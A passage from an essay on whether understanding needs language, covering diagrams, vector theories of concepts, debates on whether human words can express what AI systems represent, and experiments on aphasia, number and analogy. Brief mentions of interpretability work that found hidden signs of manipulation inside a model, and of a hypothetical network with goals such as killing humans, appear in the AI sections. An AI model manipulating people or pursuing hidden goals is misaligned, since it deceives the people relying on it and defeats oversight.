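2. Pulley A hangs from the left end of another rope. This rope runs over pulley B, then under pulley C and up to the ceiling. Pulley B also hangs from the ceiling.
3. Pulley C supports the rest of the second weight.

Larkin and Simon watched people work on a problem about two weights in a system of ropes and pulleys. The problem asks how many times heavier the second weight is than the first, assuming that the ropes and pulleys weigh nothing, there is no friction, and nothing is moving. Everyone they watched drew a sketch on paper.

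If the first weight is 1, the first rope has a tension of 1 on both sides of pulley A. Pulley A therefore pulls down with a force of 1 + 1 = 2, which is the tension all along the second rope. Two stretches of that rope hold up pulley C, so pulley C can support 2 + 2 = 4. The first rope supports another 1, so the second weight is 4 + 1 = 5.

The hard part is finding the right facts at each step. Larkin and Simon modelled a solver who has the problem as a list of short statements, reads through them in order, and has to check 138 items to reach the answer. The last step takes 31 of those checks, partly because the solver has to make sure that no other rope supports the second weight. A solver with a diagram uses the same laws of physics but hardly needs to search, because everything attached to a pulley is drawn next to it. At each step this solver has at most two neighbouring places to look,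 and any wrong attempt fails immediately.

The figure of 138 depends on the search procedure Larkin and Simon assumed, and they did not time anyone solving the problem. A cleverer reader would need fewer checks. Still, the general point seems right, and it applies to other subjects. In geometry, a sentence about a line crossing two parallel lines does not mention the eight angles this creates, but anyone who draws the lines can see them.

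People can also use diagrams to explain things to each other. A teacher could explain the pulley problem by pointing at a sketch and writing a number beside each rope. But the learner would have to know that a line stands for a rope and a circle for a pulley, and that a rope has the same tension all the way along. Larkin and Simon suggest that physics students who refuse to draw diagrams may lack the rules for drawing conclusions from them. So the teacher wouldn't need sentences at that moment, but would still rely on shared symbols and earlier teaching.

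William Thurston, an American mathematician who won the Fields Medal for his work on geometry, thought that people understand much of mathematics without words. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he wrote that mathematicians use their spatial sense and their sense of bodily movement as well as language and logic. One person may think of a derivative as the slope of a tangent, another as a speed and another as a rule for manipulating symbols. These ways of thinking give the same answers, but they feel different and suggest different next steps. Thurston also noticed that people take in pictures easily but have trouble drawing what they imagine, so mathematicians have more and better figures in their heads than in their papers.

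Thurston said that two expert mathematicians talking in private draw, gesture and make sound effects, and can get an idea across in minutes. In a published paper, the writer translates the idea into symbols and logic, and the reader tries to translate it back. This is only one mathematician's testimony, but it is good evidence that experts understand more than the formal proof. It is weaker evidence that they could explain a proof without language, because the experts he describes are also talking, and have spent years learning the same definitions.

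### Concepts as vectors

In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) argues that brains build models of the world before they acquire any language. Mice, for example, have no words, but they work out how to move objects and reach their goals in places they have never been. Language then lets people share such models and combine them in new ways. Tenenbaum represents the models as programs that compute with probabilities, so in his account thought still uses symbols, though not the words of any spoken language.

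Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues (2024), in *Why concepts are (probably) vectors*, propose that human concepts are vectors, or lists of numbers, perhaps thousands or millions long. They argue that vectors can do everything psychologists need concepts to do, such as capture how similar things are. The psychologist Roger Shepard used a computer to place things as points, with the distance between two points based on how alike people judged the two things to be. For colours, this method produces a circle, the familiar colour wheel. As in a word embedding, no single coordinate means anything on its own.

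Differences between vectors can represent some relations, as in the arithmetic that leads from "king" to "queen". Piantadosi and colleagues acknowledge that this arithmetic often works imperfectly and that other geometric comparisons fit human analogies better.

Composition seems harder, because a mind has to keep track of which things go together. Suppose someone knows that George Washington was born in Virginia and Lyndon Johnson in Texas. Adding the vectors for the two men and the two states would lose the information about who was born where. One solution is to multiply each man's vector by his state's vector, number by number, and then add the products. The table does this with vectors of only four numbers.

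| Item | Vector |
|---|---|
| Virginia | (1, −1, 1, 1) |
| Texas | (1, −1, −1, −1) |
| Washington | (−1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Johnson | (−1, −1, 1, −1) |
| Virginia × Washington | (−1, −1, 1, 1) |
| Texas × Johnson | (−1, 1, −1, 1) |
| Sum of the two products | (−2, 0, 0, 2) |

The last row stores both facts. To find where Johnson was born, we divide it by Johnson's vector, number by number, which gives (2, 0, 0, −2). We then compare the result with each state's vector by multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. For Texas this gives 2 + 0 + 0 + 2 = 4, and for Virginia 2 + 0 + 0 − 2 = 0, so the answer is Texas. Dividing by Washington's vector instead gives 4 for Virginia and 0 for Texas.

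The numbers in this example make the unwanted fact cancel exactly. With long random vectors it cancels approximately, because two such vectors are nearly always close to perpendicular. Multiplication gives the same result in either order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would get the same vector. Shuffling the numbers of one vector in a fixed way before multiplying solves that problem. With these operations, vectors can encode lists, tree diagrams and logical formulas.

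Piantadosi and colleagues use an example from arithmetic to explain what makes one of these vectors mean "Texas". A computer that handles only whole numbers can store ½ as (1, 2) and ⅓ as (1, 3). It adds them with the rule (a, b) + (c, d) = (ad + cb, bd), which gives (5, 6), or ⅚. The first number in each pair is the numerator only because of how the computer uses it. Brandom similarly argues that words get their meaning from the inferences people make with them, though he also thinks people must hold one another to those inferences. If the comparison is fair, a brain or a machine could store a concept as numbers, and the concept could still have the kind of inferential connections Brandom describes.

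The theory doesn't fully explain how its two parts fit together. The method for storing facts works best with random vectors, but if the vectors for "robin" and "penguin" were random, they would be no more alike than those for "robin" and "carburettor". Piantadosi and colleagues suggest that the mind may transform the same vector differently for different tasks, but they leave the details for later work. Vectors can also represent any computation, so showing that they can represent human concepts is only weak evidence that brains use them. The proposal is better supported as an account of how concepts could work than of how they do work in people.

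Even so, it undermines the contrast between people who use words and machines that use numbers, because people may also compute with something like long lists of numbers, and language models take in and produce words. Piantadosi and colleagues think people produce a definition by putting a vector into words, and that a phrase such as "items you'd take from your home in a fire" can create a new vector on the spot. They don't present their theory as an alternative to language. But sharing a format would not guarantee sharing concepts, just as two books in the same alphabet may be in different languages.

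Understanding without words would not let people explain things to one another without shared symbols. Two copies of the same network could exchange activations directly because each number plays the same role in both, but two brains don't match up in this way.

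## Four views on whether human language can express what AI systems represent

If people need shared symbols to explain things to one another, they can explain what a neural network represents only if they have symbols that fit it. Researchers disagree about whether human language can supply these symbols. Some expect capable AI systems to end up with concepts much like ours, which would make translation fairly easy. Some think ordinary words can describe whatever concepts a machine has, even if the descriptions are long. Some think people will have to coin new words. Others doubt that any account of these systems is short enough for a person to follow.

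### Convergence on the same concepts

The AI researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the world has natural divisions, which most good learners will find. Babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before they heard it. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) takes this as evidence that people divide up the world in similar ways. It also proves a theorem about when one mind's concept must be recoverable from another's.

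Imagine a sealed container of gas. Alice thinks about it in terms of temperature. Bob makes the same predictions about the gas but may think in quite different terms. Alice's concept has two useful properties:

1. Once she knows the temperature, the exact state of the molecules on the left tells her nothing more about the molecules on the right.
2. She can work out the temperature from either side alone.

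Wentworth and Lorell call a concept with both properties a natural latent. If Bob's concepts also account fully for the connection between the two sides, they must contain everything the sides have in common, including the temperature. So whatever Bob's concepts are, some rule turns them into Alice's.

The theorem fails without the second property. Suppose Alice thinks about two flips of a biased coin in terms of its exact bias, which nobody can work out from one flip. Bob could account for any connection between the flips just by remembering the first one, but he could not recover Alice's concept from that flip.

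Small errors do little harm. Suppose Alice flips a coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats this. Her two answers will nearly always agree, so Bob, who thinks in terms of the coin's exact bias, can nearly always tell which side she noted. If every bias was equally likely to begin with, Bob's remaining uncertainty is at most about 0.12 bits, compared with 1 bit for the flip of a fair coin.

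Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They give three reasons. Training a network on many tasks leaves fewer representations that work for all of them. Larger networks are more likely to be able to represent the best solution. Networks also tend toward simple solutions, which rules out many of the odd ones.

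But networks could come to represent the world in similar ways without representing it as people do. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that some of the similarity may arise because developers often try to make AI systems imitate people. They also limit their argument to systems trained for many tasks, since a network that only predicts protein structures may find shortcuts that are useless for anything else.

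Wentworth and Lorell's theorem has a similar limitation. If Alice is a person and Bob is a machine, the theorem shows that the machine has the concept of temperature, at least implicitly. The machine could still have many other concepts that Alice lacks. The theorem also assumes that both make the same predictions about the gas. If a machine has a concept that lets it predict something better than people can, this assumption fails for those predictions.

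Convergence may also depend on the kind of concept. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay about AI that can match or exceed people generally, points out that we have replaced the ancient Greeks' concepts of fundamental physics but not their concept of a dog. The features people already use to recognise dogs may be the best ones for an AI system to track too, but a system that gets better at physics may well need concepts that nobody has yet.

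### Describing machine concepts in existing words

Human language may be able to express machine concepts it has no words for, because people can combine ordinary words in endless ways. English has no common word for the day after tomorrow, which German calls *übermorgen*, but English speakers have no trouble talking about it. A machine concept without a name may likewise just need a phrase, a paragraph or a few pages.

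The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that a description of what an AI system represents should contain more than a list of active concepts. If researchers find that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a network, it could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". They need to know the proposition, which is what a whole sentence expresses, and the network's attitude to it. A bank should be much more worried by a network that has the goal of denying loans to a certain group than by one that believes the group is often denied them.

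Chalmers proposes a "thought log", a running record of a system's goals, beliefs and probabilities. A chess program's log might record the goal of winning, an 80 per cent probability of winning if it moves its queen to f8, and the resulting goal of making that move. A fuller log would also show which beliefs led to which. Chalmers wants to define beliefs and goals loosely enough that even a thermostat has something like them, so researchers can keep a log without first deciding whether machines have minds.

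This project resembles a thought experiment by the philosopher David Lewis, in which we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and must work out what he believes, wants and means. Nobody knows that much about a person's brain, but engineers can inspect all of a network's weights and activations and test what it does with other inputs.

Researchers can check both when an activation appears and what changes when they alter it, as in Freiesleben's test for single neurons. Chalmers describes an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues did both. They trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained a small program called a probe to read from the network's activations which squares held black pieces. When they altered the activations so that a black piece would read as white, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. This is good evidence that the network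 represented propositions such as "There is a black piece on e4".

A probe, however, can only look for a proposition somebody has already thought of, and training it requires examples where people know whether the proposition is true. Chalmers notes that a thought log would need a more open-ended method. He also allows that our language may be unable to express some of a machine's propositions, in which case the log would need new notation and might still capture them imperfectly.

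The greater difficulty with using existing words is the length of the descriptions. If a concept takes three pages to describe, people can hardly use it in a sentence, let alone compare it with another concept of the same kind.

### Coining new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts. They picture two overlapping sets, one of human concepts and one of machine concepts, which gives three regions:

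| Region | Who has the concept |
|---|---|
| Human-only | People have it and the machine lacks it |
| Machine-only | The machine has it and people lack it |
| Shared | Both have it, at least roughly |

Hewitt and colleagues take their example of a concept that only a machine has from the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game surprised expert players, and AlphaGo went on to win. The researchers suspect the program had recognised a general pattern that people still haven't identified. They expect even the concepts that people and machines share to differ on close inspection.

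They propose neologisms, or new words, for communicating in both directions. A word for a machine-only concept would help people understand the machine, and a word for a human-only concept would help them control it. (They have trained a language model to respond to a few such words.)

Hewitt and colleagues argue, in part, that the words people keep using carry a moderate amount of detail. Nobody has a word for the exact position of the chairs around their own table, because they would almost never use it. "Thing" applies to everything, so it conveys very little. The researchers think AI research has similar extremes. A complete record of a network's calculations is accurate but too detailed to understand, while a record of its inputs and outputs gives too little idea of what it will do next. The words people keep using can also combine with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat" and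 "courthouse".

Hewitt and colleagues also warn of confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what one expects to find. OpenAI researchers found a single neuron whose activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues argue that a name like this encourages people to assume that the network has the human concept of sentiment. They would call the network's concept sentiment-M, with M for machine, as a reminder that the two probably differ. This seems a sensible precaution, but the label doesn't show where they differ, and it would mislead people if the two turned out to be the same.

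Hewitt and colleagues agree that ordinary words may be able to describe any machine concept, but they argue that communication would be very slow if people had to give a description every time instead of using a word such as "house". Descriptions get longer quickly when concepts build on one another. Suppose a network has ten unnamed concepts. Describing the simplest takes ten ordinary words, and describing each of the others takes ten ordinary words and two mentions of the concept before it. If each concept gets a one-word name, all ten definitions together take 118 words, but without names, describing the tenth concept alone takes 10,230.

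They also reject the idea that people and machines will converge. When machines were worse than people at most things, improving usually made them more like people. Hewitt and colleagues expect machines that surpass people to become less like people again. They may be right, but superhuman performance doesn't always require new concepts. For example, calculators multiply better than people do, but their multiplication involves no concepts that people lack.

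A new word also does not guarantee understanding. Cappelen and Dever, in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, imagine an AI system that searches medical records, weather data and crime reports to find out why people in a community are dying younger. The cause it finds is not disease, violence or anything else we have a category for. People could introduce the word "gloobish" to mean "has whatever feature makes the system's red light flash". Or they could use it as a name for the feature itself and rely on the system to determine which feature that is. In both cases, a nurse could tell a doctor that a patient is gloobish, and the doctor could act on it, though neither would understand why the patient is in danger.

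Hewitt and colleagues accept this distinction between referring to a concept and understanding it. They think a new word will succeed only if the concept is just beyond what the learner already knows. Their proposal therefore offers little help with concepts far beyond the learner's knowledge.

### Doubting that there is a short account

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton argues that building human knowledge into AI systems helps at first but eventually loses to general methods that use more computation. Chess researchers spent years building human knowledge of the game into their programs, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. The same happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Sutton thinks the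 general methods win because the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex".

If that is right, neural networks may work so well partly because nobody confined them to human categories. In Communications of the ACM in 2023, Robin Hill asks why anyone would expect a network that recognises dogs to have a node for wet noses. People in the West once explained personality in terms of blood, bile, melancholy and phlegm, but today they would be surprised to find those categories in a network.

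However, Sutton's argument is about what developers should build into a system, not what people can find in it afterwards. A network free to develop its own concepts may still develop some that people know. For instance, the Othello network represented the board as a person would describe it, by which pieces were on which squares.

Hendrycks and Hiscott, in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), argue more directly that short explanations will fail. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, which is a billionth of a terabyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could probably have built a much smaller model. Any summary will leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there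 were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, people would have solved that problem long ago.

This is a strong argument that no paragraph can stand in for a whole model, but people usually want to know something narrower, such as why the model refused a particular loan. A paragraph can explain yesterday's storm without explaining all weather. Similarly, a model with a trillion weights might have refused one applicant mainly because her income was irregular.

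Hendrycks and Hiscott do not think that AI systems are beyond understanding. They recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead of tracing individual neurons and circuits, much as meteorologists study the weather without following every molecule in the atmosphere. In May 2025, they judged that more than a decade of work on tracing mechanisms had produced almost nothing useful. For example, one method for highlighting the parts of an image that matter to a network gave much the same results after researchers had set some of the network's layers to random values. Their judgment now looks too harsh for interpretability research in general, because Anthropic researchers have since found hidden signs of manipulation inside a model.

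### Whether a wholly untranslatable scheme makes sense

A more extreme claim is that a machine's concepts could be so foreign that no human language could express any of them. The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought this claim makes no sense. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) ties having a conceptual scheme, the whole set of concepts with which people sort the world, to having a language. He treats languages that translate into one another as expressing the same scheme. A completely different scheme would then be a language we could not translate at all, and Davidson asks what could make us think it was a language.

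One answer is that its speakers organise the world differently. But organising something means arranging the things in it, as when people organise a closet. To say that the speakers arrange the same things differently, we would have to know which things they were talking about, and then we could translate some of what they said.

Another answer is that their sentences fit all the evidence there could ever be. For Davidson, that just means the sentences are true. The foreign scheme would therefore have to be largely true but untranslatable. Davidson thinks we cannot make sense of this, because we have no grasp of truth in a language apart from translation. For example, to state when the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true, an English speaker translates it and says that it is true if and only if snow is white.

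Davidson also argues that we can't begin to interpret other speakers without assuming that they are right about most things. Suppose a ketch sails past and a friend with good eyesight admires the "yawl", a similar sailing boat with its rear mast further back. You would probably conclude that your friend uses the word "yawl" differently, not that your friend misjudged where the mast is. With complete strangers, we would have to make such adjustments all the time. Because we would make sense of them by finding agreement, we could never be in a position to judge that their concepts were radically different from ours.

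Davidson's argument allows for smaller differences between languages. One language may have words with no equivalent in another, and what is easy to say in one may be hard to say in the other. In a later passage quoted by Lynch, Davidson writes that we can explain the differences between cultures and between people "with sympathy and effort". His argument sets no limit on how much effort this could take, so it doesn't conflict with Hendrycks and Hiscott's claim about how long an explanation would have to be.

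Davidson's argument may not even defeat the extreme claim. In *On the Concept of a Conceptual Scheme*, McGinn argues that we cannot form the concept of an alien scheme but that such schemes might exist anyway, just as algebra exists although dogs can't form the concept of it. Cappelen and Dever add that Davidson's method may not work on machines, because it interprets speakers by their beliefs and desires, which an AI system might lack. They also think we could recognise that a system was sorting things intelligently and still find that none of our categories matched its own.

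Neural networks make this last possibility easier to take seriously. Davidson's interpreter can observe only the speakers' behaviour, and so has to translate what they say to learn that they have concepts at all. The bank's engineers can also experiment on direction 4,017 itself, so they can have good evidence that the network uses a concept before they can translate it.

Language models learn from human writing, which is a reason to doubt that their conceptual scheme is wholly foreign to ours. In *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, the media theorist Shane Denson uses Davidson's argument to question whether language models create separate worlds of their own. Fazi, in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, replies that they do construct "a representational world within". Cappelen and Dever caution that a system that writes English sentences may not mean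 by them what English speakers would.

### Expressible in principle and short enough to use

A description can be possible in principle and still be useless. Suppose a network decides on loans using 20 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, which can combine in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways. If the network refuses everyone for whom at least 11 of the facts are true, one sentence describes the rule completely. But if it refuses half of the combinations in no particular pattern, the only complete description is a list. At 50 combinations to a page, the list would be more than 10,000 pages long, and no applicant or engineer could use it as an explanation, even if every line were in plain English.

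A new word would not help with these refusals, because people learn a word by picking up the pattern in how others use it, and the refusals have no pattern. New words would help with the ten concepts that build on one another, since their descriptions are long only when the concepts have no names. New words can therefore shorten a description that is long for lack of vocabulary, but not one that is long because its subject is irregular.

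Many of a network's concepts probably fall between these extremes and have a short description that is right most of the time. A rule that gave the right answer for 95 per cent of the combinations would still be wrong about more than 52,000 of them. Such a rule might be good enough to give an applicant a rough idea of how the bank makes decisions, but not for an auditor who has to rule out a rare, disastrous mistake.

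### What would settle the disagreement

How far each view is right depends largely on facts about networks and people. One is whether networks' concepts become more like ours as the networks improve, and whether this continues once they outperform us. If so, fewer concepts will need translating. For those that do, researchers can test whether descriptions in ordinary words let people predict what a network will do in new cases, and how long the descriptions have to be.

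When a machine's concept takes too long to describe in ordinary language, researchers can test whether people can learn it, name it and apply it correctly to new cases. They can also build systems that have to reason in human concepts and compare them with systems that don't. If the restricted systems do just as well, AI's success does not depend on being free of human categories. People may have to choose between systems they can understand and systems that work better if the restricted ones do much worse.

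## Experiments on reasoning, teaching and analogy in people and animals

If a machine has concepts that nobody can yet describe, people may have to start learning them without words. How much they could learn depends on what people can do without language or analogy. Psychologists have studied this in adults who have lost language, in speakers of a language without number words, in animals and young children, and in students learning to make stone tools.

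### Reasoning after losing language

Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested three men with severe aphasia (S.A., S.O. and P.R.). All three had extensive damage to the left side of the brain and had trouble working out who did what in a sentence. When they heard "The man killed the lion", they had to choose between a picture of that event and one of the lion killing the man. None did better than chance.

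Order matters in arithmetic too, since 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 have different answers. The men rarely had trouble with that.

| Test | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken sentences such as "The man killed the lion" (out of 100; guessing gives 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Subtractions such as 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 (out of 40) | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Divisions such as 60 ÷ 12 and 12 ÷ 60 (out of 40) | 37 | 34 | 38 |
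| Expressions with brackets (out of 64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |

The men made more mistakes with brackets, but seldom because they ignored the brackets. The answer to 36 ÷ (3 × 2) is 6, but someone who ignores the brackets and works from left to right gets 24. S.A. made that kind of mistake four times, P.R. twice and S.O. once. The men could also keep applying a rule indefinitely. When S.O. had to write ever larger numbers without reaching 3, he wrote 2.9, 2.99, 2.995 and so on.

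The men worked with digits and may have turned them into words in their heads, though this seems unlikely for S.O. When he labelled a set of counters, he wrote the correct number word only 14 per cent of the time but the correct digit every time. So he could calculate without reliable number words, though he still used symbols.

Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, gave two people with severe aphasia a task that depends less on what they learned at school. They saw one list of numbers turn into another and had to work out the rule. For example, [5, 7] might become [7, 5, 7]. The rule could be to copy either the last number or the largest number to the front. A new list, such as [8, 6, 3], would show which is right, because the first rule gives [3, 8, 6, 3] and the second gives [8, 8, 6, 3]. S.A., by then 78, found 19 of 25 rules, and G.S., a 50-year-old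 man, found 39 of 40. Neither differed significantly from people without aphasia. On a standard test in which people complete a pattern of shapes, both scored well above the average for their age.

Kean and colleagues also scanned the brains of healthy adults while they judged arguments. In an easy argument, the premises were that a large block can't be yellow and that the block was large, and the conclusion was that it wasn't yellow. A harder argument used the same rule, but the second premise was that the block was yellow, and the conclusion was that it wasn't large. Both require about the same amount of reading, but the second requires more reasoning. The brain's language areas responded about equally to both, while some other areas responded more to the harder one. But the language areas responded slightly more when people searched for a number rule than when they applied one they already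 knew.

The brain's language areas can be active during a task that does not require them. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* found that these areas are active when people think about pictured events, but that people can do the task without them. The study included two people with aphasia, S.A. and P.R.

Other studies of aphasia suggest that reasoning does depend on language. The review *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language and Other Brain Asymmetries?* describes work by Baldo and colleagues, who found that stroke patients with worse language also did worse at sorting cards and completing visual patterns. Patients with aphasia had particular trouble with patterns that required them to reason about relations. Kean and colleagues reply that language areas lie close to areas that support reasoning, so one stroke can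 easily damage both. This is a good explanation of the correlation. A few people who reason well after losing most of their language are stronger evidence about whether reasoning requires language than many people who have lost some of both abilities.

*Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* argues that the people in the best-known cases have lost grammar but still understand single words, and may still talk to themselves silently. This fits the three men who did arithmetic, who matched at least 60 of 66 spoken words to the right pictures. The evidence that adults can reason without grammar is therefore stronger than the evidence that they can reason without any words.

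Fedorenko and colleagues also give evidence that having language does not guarantee good reasoning. People with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder, often have intellectual disabilities although their language is close to typical. Watumull's opposing view rests on aesthetics and linguistic theory. It is hard to reconcile with people who can still solve new problems after losing most of their language, unless they retain more language internally than the tests detect.

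### Reasoning before learning language

Everyone in the aphasia studies learned to reason while they still had language. Varley and colleagues accept that number words and grammar may help children learn mathematics, even if adults no longer need them for it. Studying people who never learned a language would better test whether language helps people learn these skills.

Some deaf children come close to that situation, because they can't hear speech and nobody around them knows a sign language. According to Fedorenko and colleagues, people who grow up this way can still learn mathematics and reason about causes and relations, though some kinds of reasoning develop late. The delays are hard to interpret, because a child without language may lack something that reasoning requires, or may just have missed years of being told things.

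Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey tested whether young children can reason with the concepts "or" and "not". If a child knows that a sticker is in cup A or cup B, sees that A is empty, and looks in B, she may have reasoned "It is in A or B, and it is not in A, so it is in B." But she may only have thought "maybe A" and "maybe B", then crossed off A. To separate these possibilities, Mody and Carey used four cups, with one sticker in the first pair and another in the second. When the researcher showed that one cup in the first pair was empty, the other cup in that pair had to contain a sticker, while each cup in the second pair only might. Children of three and older tended to choose the cup that was certain to contain a sticker, but children of two and a half did not.

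Carey (2023) concludes in *Do nonlinguistic creatures deploy mental symbols for logical connectives in reasoning?* that animals and children who have not yet learned language probably don't make logical inferences of this kind. Kean and colleagues mention that young children may instead fail because they have trouble keeping track of complicated tasks. So it is still possible that people need language to acquire the concepts "or" and "not" but can later use them without it.

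### Exact numbers without number words

*How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2026) argues that language makes abstract concepts easier to reason about by representing them compactly, and gives exact number as an example. The Pirahã, who live in the Brazilian Amazon, offer a way to test this. In *Number as a cognitive technology*, Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008) asked Pirahã speakers to describe sets of one to ten spools of thread. When the researchers started with one spool and added more, everyone used *hói* for one. When they started with ten and took spools away, some people used *hói* for as many as six. The word seems to mean something like "few", and the researchers concluded that the language has no word for any exact number, even one.

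Fourteen adults then had to lay out as many balloons as there were spools. Nine of them also did the hardest version, in which the researcher dropped the spools into a cup.

| What the researcher did with the spools | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Laid them in an even row in front of the participant | 54 of 56 |
| Laid them in a row with uneven gaps | 50 of 56 |
| Laid them in a row pointing away from the participant | 24 of 56 |
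| Laid them in a row, then hid them behind a folder | 24 of 56 |
| Dropped them one by one into a cup | 12 of 36 |

In the first two tasks, people could put a balloon beside each spool. They could do this without knowing how many spools there were, as long as they saw that seven balloons don't match eight spools. In the other tasks, they had to keep track of the amount across time or space, and they mostly estimated. Their errors were typically about 15 to 20 per cent of the number of spools, or one or two spools out of eight.

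Frank and colleagues think number words are a tool for remembering an exact quantity and comparing it with another later, and conclude that the words don't create the idea of an exact quantity. *Language as a Cognitive Technology* (Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson, 2008) supports this with a study in which English speakers performed like the Pirahã when they couldn't count. Even people who have had number words all their lives apparently rely on using them during the task.

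The result in the first row of the table is disputed. In an earlier study, Peter Gordon found that Pirahã speakers made mistakes even when they could match objects one to one. Frank and colleagues suspect that Gordon's objects, AA batteries on an uneven surface, rolled around. *The debate over maths in the Amazon*, a post on the blog Cognition and Culture, reports that the psychologists Stanislas Dehaene and Elizabeth Spelke doubted Frank's result, and that Spelke said the experiment might have been biased. Caleb Everett and Keren Madora repeated the task in 2012 and found that speakers could not consistently match more than three objects. They suggested that people in the village Frank's team visited had done better because they had already had some number lessons.

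It is uncertain whether people without number words have the idea of exactly eight, but all these studies found that they have trouble remembering that amount. A memory aid for exact amounts need not be a spoken or written word, since digits were enough for S.O. Knots on a string or pebbles in a bag might also work. People seem to need some symbol or object that records the exact amount when the things themselves are out of sight.

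### Seeing that two relations match

Psychologists often test animals on a very simple kind of analogy. An animal sees a pair of identical shapes, such as two circles, and then chooses between a pair of squares and a pair made up of a triangle and a star. The squares are correct because they are also identical. If the first pair is a circle and a cross, the triangle and star are correct. No shape appears in both the first pair and the choices, so the animal can't succeed by looking for the same shape again.

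For years, the only chimpanzees to pass this test had learned an artificial language. *Language-Naive Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Judge Relations Between Relations in a Conceptual Matching-to-Sample Task* (Thompson, Oden and Boysen, 1997) reports that three chimpanzees that had not learned one did as well as Sarah, a chimpanzee trained with plastic "words". The researchers rewarded either choice, so the animals could not have learned the answers from the rewards.

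The three chimpanzees had, however, learned to match one token with pairs of identical objects and another with pairs of different ones. Thompson and colleagues thought this training explained the success of both groups. An animal with a token for "same" can treat that relation almost as if it were an object. It no longer has to compare two relations, because two circles and two squares both bring the same token to mind. On this interpretation, the chimpanzees needed symbols but not grammar or conversation.

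Crows seem able to reason by analogy without being trained on analogies. Smirnova, Zorina and colleagues (2015), in *Crows Spontaneously Exhibit Analogical Reasoning*, first trained two hooded crows to choose a card that matched another, for instance in colour or shape. When the crows then saw pairs of items that matched only in how the items were related, they chose the correct pair far more often than chance would predict, without practice.

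These experiments are good evidence that animals can respond to "same" and "different" without language, but weaker evidence that they can make the kind of analogy that matters for explanation. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli pointed out in 2008 that an animal could pass by noticing how much variety there is in each pair. Two circles have no variety, and neither do two squares. A person who compares an atom to the solar system carries over a set of connected relations and draws new conclusions from them, which these tests don't require an animal to do.

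Children match relations better when they hear words for those relations. In *Relational Language and the Development of Relational Mapping*, Loewenstein and Gentner (2005) used two similar boxes, each with a card on top, a card inside and a card underneath. A child watched a researcher put the winning card in one of these positions at the first box, then had to find the winning card in the same position at the second. Children who were about three and a half did better if the researcher said "I'm putting this *on* the box" than if they said "I'm putting this *here*". They still did better days later, when the researcher no longer used those words.

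Older children could do this without help, but they struggled when the boxes contained objects that looked alike in different places. The words "top", "middle" and "bottom" helped them more than "on", "in" and "under" did. Structure-mapping theory would predict this, because "top", "middle" and "bottom" form a connected order. Dedre Gentner and colleagues later gave a similar task to deaf children in Turkey who had grown up without a sign language and had no regular gestures for these positions. The deaf children did worse than hearing children who had performed similarly on another test.

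Fedorenko and colleagues doubt that results like these show children thinking in words. A child can learn a concept by hearing a word for it and then use the concept without the word, just as someone who learns from a picture need not think in pictures. But this objection matters less for how people might come to share a machine's concepts, since that depends on learning them. Hearing a word seems to help children notice a relation they might otherwise have missed.

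### How an analogy changes what people understand

The studies of animals and children test whether they can see that two relations match. Psychologists have also tested whether seeing such a match helps adults understand something new.

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, used a problem about a patient with an inoperable stomach tumour. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in front of it, while a weaker ray would harm neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet. About one person in ten thought of this without help.

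Some people first read a story about a general who wanted to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads would explode if a whole army marched over them, so the general sent small groups along several roads to meet at the fortress. Across Gick and Holyoak's experiments, roughly three people in ten solved the medical problem after reading such a story. When the researchers suggested that the story might help, about three-quarters solved it. Most people could therefore use the analogy, but many didn't notice that it was relevant.

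Pedone, Hummel and Holyoak (2001), in *The Use of Diagrams in Analogical Problem Solving*, showed people diagrams of several lines meeting at one point, which could help them solve the medical problem. People seldom thought of using a still diagram without a hint, but they were more likely to see its relevance by themselves when it had moving arrows. Everyone still read the problem in words, so the experiment shows only that the helpful comparison can be a picture.

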